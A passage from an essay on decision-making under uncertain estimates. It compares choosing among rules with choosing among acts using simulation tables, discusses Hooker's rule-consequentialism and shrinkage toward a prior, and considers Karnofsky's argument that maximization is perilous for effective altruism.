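| 1,000 acts, σ = 3 | 1.03 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 acts, σ = 4 | 0.79 | 12.6 |
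| 10 rules, σ = 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 10 rules, with a tenth of the error variance common to all cases | 0.62 | 1.24 |

In the basic comparison, evaluating rules instead of acts gives a much more accurate forecast but leads to a slightly worse choice. It would lead to better choices if the standard deviation of the errors for acts were above about 3.1.

Choosing among rules can also work better than choosing among acts if the errors in act estimates are heavy-tailed or vary in size. An error of 100 in a single case raises a rule's average over 100 cases by only 1, but it can determine which of 1,000 acts looks best.

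The last row shows the main weakness of this argument. If someone judges every case of promise-keeping by the same mistaken theory of what is good for people, considering more cases won't correct the mistake. When only a tenth of the error variance is systematic in this way, the value of the chosen rule falls by more than a third.

Choosing the rule with the highest estimated value also leads to disappointment, but the disappointment is small here because there are few rules and each has a long record. If the agent adds exceptions until it has 100 rules with 10 cases each, and the rules' true values are as spread out as before, the true value of the chosen rule rises only from 0.99 to 1.04, while the disappointment rises from 0.18 to 1.9. With enough exceptions, each rule covers a single case, and choosing a rule is the same as choosing an act.

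Hooker defends rule-consequentialism, which says an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one whose widespread acceptance has the highest expected value. Keeping a promise can then be right even when breaking it would do slightly more good. But people still have to estimate which code is best, so the theory doesn't avoid the curse.

A stronger objection is that an agent with a sound prior doesn't need separate rules. It can use the record of past promises as its prior and shrink its estimate for the present promise accordingly. In the example above, the reliability is 0.2, so the agent should break a promise only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 40, which would happen about four times in a million. The agent would keep almost every promise, as it would under the rule, but could still recognize a real exception.

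This is the better method when the agent's prior and error model are right. But someone who underestimates their own errors will find too many exceptions, and a firm rule protects them from that. Hooker's point about trust also still applies, since other people can see whether someone keeps promises but can't easily check the prior behind a decision to break one.

### Is maximization perilous?

In 2022 Karnofsky extended his earlier doubts about literal estimates to maximization itself, which he called "perilous". He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Its members disagree about what the good is and can't reliably define or measure it, so someone who maximizes one account of it may sacrifice other things that matter. Karnofsky thought the movement had mostly avoided this because its members were sensible and moderate, not because its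 ideas required moderation.

A defender of maximization can reply that this is an argument about decision procedures. If single-minded maximizing does harm, anyone who wants to do the most good has a reason to avoid it. Ord had answered Karnofsky's 2011 post in much the same way. This reply defends the goal but doesn't settle how moderate to be, which people must also judge from uncertain estimates.

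Moderation also reduces expected value, by an amount that depends on how reliable the estimates are. Suppose one programme appears to save ten times as many lives per dollar as a typical one. If the estimate is exact, moving half the budget from that programme to typical ones saves 45% fewer lives. If the estimate's reliability is 0.1, the programme's expected benefit per dollar is only 1.9 times that of a typical one, and the same move saves about 24% fewer lives in expectation.
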